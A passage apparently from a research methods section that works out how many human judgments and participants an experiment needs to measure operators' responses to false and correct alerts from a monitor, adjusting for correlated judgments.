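Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people act on most flags and others on few. If each person judges m false flags, and any two of their judgments have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 false flags per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so each condition needs about 720 judgments from 36 people.

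Measuring H is harder. To detect the rise from 0.80 to 0.88 in the same example, each condition needs about 325 independent judgments of correct flags. Collecting that many at a precision of 0.8 per cent would take about 41,000 alerts, so researchers would need to include more correct flags than operators normally see. With five correct flags per person and the same correlation, each condition would need about 90 people. A fifth of the alerts would then be correct, so the precision shown in the second condition would have to be 20 per cent. Operators might trust such a monitor more than a real one, so the researchers should repeat part of the experiment with far fewer correct flags.
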